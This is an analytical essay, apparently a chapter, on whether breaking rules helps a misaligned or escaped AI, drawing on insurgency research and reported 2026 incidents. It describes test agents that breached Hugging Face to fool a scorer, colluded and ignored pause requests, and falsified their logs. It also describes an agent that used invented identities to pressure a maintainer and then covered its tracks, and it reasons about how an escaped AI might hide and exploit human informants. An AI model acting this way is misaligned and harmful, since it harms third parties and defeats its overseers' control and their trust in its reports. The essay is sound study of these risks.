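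Even if Reiter and Stam are right, choosing wars carefully would not help people whom an AI attacks without warning. Similar care could help earlier, when people decide whether to build or deploy a dangerous system, but voters in most countries have little say in that decision.

### Why atrocities backfire and why they sometimes work

Violence against civilians usually seems to be a poor way to make a government give in. It is better at weakening an enemy who depends on those civilians. Chechnya and the Boer War fit this pattern. The suicide campaigns Pape studied are an exception if he counted their successes correctly.

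Researchers have proposed several reasons why such violence fails. One is that it reduces support for the attacker. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people at home and abroad, and are more likely to persuade the opponent's own supporters to change sides. For example, a soldier who might refuse to shoot unarmed students has less reason to refuse if the students are shooting at him.

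Atrocities can also stiffen resistance. German bombing did not make Londoners surrender, and American bombing strengthened North Vietnamese nationalism. Fear, like anger, can drive people to resist, because those who expect soldiers to kill them whether or not they rebel may be safer with the rebels.

Arreguín-Toft warns that barbarism also risks foreign intervention and opposition at home. An attacker also loses information. To find guerrillas without harming their neighbours, an army needs the neighbours to identify them, and people whose houses it has shelled may refuse to talk.

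But fear can turn people against the rebels. Lyall points out that villagers who are shelled see that the insurgents can't protect them and may be the reason they are in danger. Villagers in several wars asked rebels to stop fighting nearby, formed militias against them or went over to the government. In one South Vietnamese province, many people hated the Americans for the shelling but moved to government-run camps, and their move broke up the guerrillas' support networks.

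Whether brutality shrinks or enlarges a rebellion may depend on how much force the attacker has. Suppose an army captures or kills 50 rebels a month and angers 80 villagers into joining them. The rebellion grows by 30 a month. If a harsher campaign removes 200 rebels a month and angers 150 villagers into joining, the rebellion shrinks by 50 a month, even though the army has angered more people. Moderate brutality could then be worse for the attacker than either restraint or extreme brutality.

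### What would carry over to an AI

A recently escaped AI would be more like a guerrilla than a conquering army. It would be weaker than the governments hunting it, and would hide on machines belonging to people those governments want to protect. The governments would have to decide whether to harm bystanders, for example by wiping every server in a data center to remove one AI. The Boer war and the villages Lyall studied suggest that harsh measures can work against an enemy who depends on its surroundings, so a rule against them may make an escaped AI harder to stop.

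This advantage could become a disadvantage if people stop giving the responders information. The owner of an infected server may notice odd traffic before any official does, and she will probably report it if she trusts the responders to remove the AI without destroying her records. If they have just ruined her neighbour's business, she may keep quiet, which would make the AI harder to find.

Whether an AI would suffer if people stopped giving it information depends on how it gathers information. Rebels need villagers to tell them when soldiers are coming, whereas an AI could read emails or watch security cameras. It would still need the people around it not to inform on it, but only while it was hiding.

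The results on terrorism and civil resistance are most relevant to an AI that relies on people to rent servers for it, repair its machines or lend it their names. Such an AI needs willing helpers, as rebels do, and losing their support would hurt it. The results are a poor guide to an AI that could maintain its own hardware and run more copies of itself instead of recruiting people.

Even an AI that needed no human help could provoke stiffer resistance, because that depends on the victims. People would probably fight harder after an attack, and officials would find it easier to justify emergency measures. But people also need the means to resist. The North Vietnamese had an army and air defences, whereas people without electricity or communications might be just as determined but unable to do much.

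An AI's attack could also bring other countries, or other AI systems that people control, into the conflict. That prospect could deter even an independent AI if it could not defeat all of them together. But an AI that disguised its attack might set potential allies against each other, as happened when participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise blamed China.

Opposition at home is less likely to restrain an AI than anything else that restrains strong states. Such states have often lost wars without being defeated on the battlefield. In Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969 but withdrew in 1973 because American opinion had turned against the war. An AI has no voters who could tire of a war or be ashamed of it. It might stop if it stood to lose more than it gained by fighting, but not because of news coverage of its victims. The growing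 success of weak sides since 1950 therefore gives humans little reason to expect to win against a stronger AI.

The gap in ability between an AI and humans could also be much larger than the gap between the sides in any of these wars. Arreguín-Toft's fivefold advantage is in soldiers and population, and people on both sides planned at human speed. Even so, he found relative power alone explains most outcomes since 1800. An AI far more capable than its opponents might win despite provoking all the reactions described here.

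Whether breaking rules would help an AI also depends on what it wants. If it wanted a government to repeal a law or grant it territory, Abrahms's results suggest that killing civilians would be a poor method, since officials would have little reason to believe that the killing would stop once they conceded. An AI that blackmailed a hospital for computing power would be closer to the kidnappers and robbers he left out, so his 7 percent figure can't be used to estimate its chances. An AI that wanted to remove people would not need concessions. The closest human comparison would be the eliminationist violence that Cochran and Downes describe, in which the victims' refusal to give in does not by itself stop the attacker.

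## What AI agents gained by breaking rules in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute found that agents they were testing had attacked computers and people outside the tests. These incidents are the first direct evidence of what an AI gains by ignoring rules that people follow.

The evidence comes from unusual conditions. All the agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and the testers had often switched off safeguards that ordinary customers can't remove. None of the agents was a superhuman adversary, and as far as anyone can tell, they were trying to pass the tests.

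### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a short code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform whose breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act.

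These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying over 70,000 messages and files, along with records of about 1,300 agent runs. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they say these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

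At first, OpenAI and Hugging Face both thought the agents were trying to steal the test answers. OpenAI (2026) said so on July 21. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reached the same view.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up a message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had earned the flag in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete that way, so they set out to fool the scorer.

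OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have handed in the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the agents took three partial sets of solutions, but these were for CyberGym, the wrong test.

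The agents also obtained credentials for databases and cloud services, and administrator-level control over several groups of servers. This access couldn't help them raise a test score, but it would have been very valuable to an AI that wanted computers to run copies of itself. The agents gained nothing because they were after a higher score, so the incident is a poor guide to what an AI with other aims would gain from the same access.

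Breaking rules let the agents do more. METR thinks communicating with each other let them reach several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Few of Reuter's bookmakers could have expected that from an employee. But the agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

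### How far the agents ignored the rules

Most of these agents fit step 2 of the argument, that a misaligned AI follows human rules only when doing so serves its aims. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help with cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

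OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had permission.

A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. These agents followed some rules even when breaking them might have helped. This did little to protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents were willing to continue.

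The test conditions also affected how often models broke rules. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that people's choices about the test caused much of the rule-breaking, although OpenAI has an interest in this result. An AI that escaped from its developer might run without such instructions and software.

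### How people found out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI rebuilds the system the agents used, which wipes the board; the agents make a new one |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
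| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company removed the agents, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack came over a weekend, and the change suggests that this may have slowed the response.

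OpenAI took longer. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

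Law and ethics do not appear to have contributed to these failures. OpenAI owned the computers the agents started from and could have stopped the test at any moment. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account of companies that explain away or overlook warnings better than it fits the claim that rules hold people back.

Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For several days, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a Chinese company as the source. Participants in RAND's exercise faced a similar problem, because they had to guess whether China or a rogue AI was attacking.

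### Guardrails that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face then needed to find out what the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys, but the log contained more than 17,000 actions, far too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial AI models hosted by other companies. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails, which could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, blocked them.

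Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without asking the developer. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while guardrails blocked its own work. Here a rule clearly held back only the human side in a fight with AI agents. But private companies had made the rule for their own services, and Hugging Face quickly found a way around it. Hugging Face was also working mainly on its own computers, so the legal limits on entering an attacker's machines were less of an obstacle.

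The guardrails probably hindered Hugging Face little, because GLM-5.2 was reportedly about as capable as some leading American models. The saving from days to hours is the difference between working with AI and working without it, so it is a better estimate of how much the guardrails would have slowed a defender who had no open model to use.

Hugging Face was lucky that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only about a month earlier. It also had the staff and hardware to run a large model. One commenter on the disclosure worried that smaller organisations would lack these, but another replied that four small AI computers would be enough.

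OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the agents gained this advantage without defeating any guardrails. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that "Safeguards applied at the vendor boundary constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else." It argues that restricting defenders' tools adds almost no safety if the likely attackers include governments, insiders or laboratories running such tests. That seems right for those attackers, but guardrails may still stop a less skilled person who depends on a hosted model and can't remove its restrictions.

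Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It told the providers about the problem and advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a model they could run themselves.

Providers could also remedy this by approving trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the break-in. For approved defenders, the guardrail becomes more of a procedure than a prohibition, and most of the delay comes before the emergency. However, a company has to apply before it knows that anyone will attack it.

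### The dispute over open models

The break-in became part of an argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, who thought the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he had a commercial reason to stress this.

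On July 24, a group of companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets many more people find and repair weaknesses, but admitted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

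In a statement published by Anthropic, its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was that a capable model might help somebody quickly make a virus that could cause a pandemic, while defending people against it would take years. He wants developers to be required to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

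The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on the narrow point that defenders need a capable model that will examine an attack, but it does little to settle the wider dispute. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so its release removed a disadvantage for Hugging Face but didn't put it ahead. Where defence is much slower than attack, as Amodei fears is the case in biology, giving both sides the same model could leave defenders worse off.

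### A maintainer who refused

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, according to its *Incident Report*. It found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

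In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It studied the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

The project required contributors to get a maintainer's consent before adding code, so the agent had to deceive a person, and it failed. The requirement also slows down honest contributors, but here it protected people from an AI.

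AISI found no evidence that the 19 actions caused real-world harm, although a few had limited effects. It also warned that the outcome was sometimes close and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer could have changed the result.

To avoid restrictions, the agent used a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, but this unusual traffic set off AISI's alarm. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

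In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not finish without going beyond its task. In others, it had what it needed to solve the task properly but broke the rules anyway, so rule-breaking was not always its best option, even for passing the test. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so it may sometimes have thought it was deceiving characters in a simulation.

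### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and that three models were involved. They behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

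Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulated environment. If so, the breaches are weak evidence about deliberate rule-breaking, because the models thought they were attacking the targets the test had given them. They gained access to working business systems.

Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on July 23 and told the three organisations four days later. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training and tightened security.

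Meta disclosed a similar case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

Experts disagree about what to conclude. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of rogue AI obscures the decisions people made. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. Agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, although the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

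Mitchell's explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well. It is less convincing for the OpenAI agents that described the attack as outside their task, or for the Mythos 5 agent that tried to hide what it had done. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points to the testers' failure to monitor the agents, which is compatible with either view.

### The consequences for agents and developers

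OpenAI responded to the rule-breaking by locking away the research model behind most of the attack and pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says these measures caused significant costs and delays, though it took some of them partly because its next model, Astra, was so capable.

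OpenAI's responders should also now pause the activity after a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company can set this rule for its own machines, whereas officials who want to switch off somebody else's computer usually have to show first that the danger is real.

The legal consequences were less clear. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In August, Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the federal hacking law. A commenter on his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the company's conduct looked more like recklessness. Help Net Security notes that the two companies' settlement didn't establish who should pay the next time a model escapes from a test.

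None of these consequences could have deterred the agents much, because an agent whose run is about to end has little to lose. Some agents exploited this by seeking out others with little budget left and urging them to try risky experiments for the group.

### Successes that nobody noticed

People can count only the incidents they discover. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three breached organisations had not noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

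Agents may also alter the evidence of what they did. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents in its records had falsified parts of their own action logs. The examples it saw were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

Undiscovered cases could make rule-breaking look less rewarding than it is. Suppose agents make 40 attempts to break into outside systems and succeed in 10. If people discover 27 of the 30 failures but only three of the 10 successes, they will count three successes in 30 attempts, a rate of 10 percent, when the true rate is 25 percent. A more capable AI would probably succeed more often and leave fewer traces, so this error could grow as AI becomes more dangerous.
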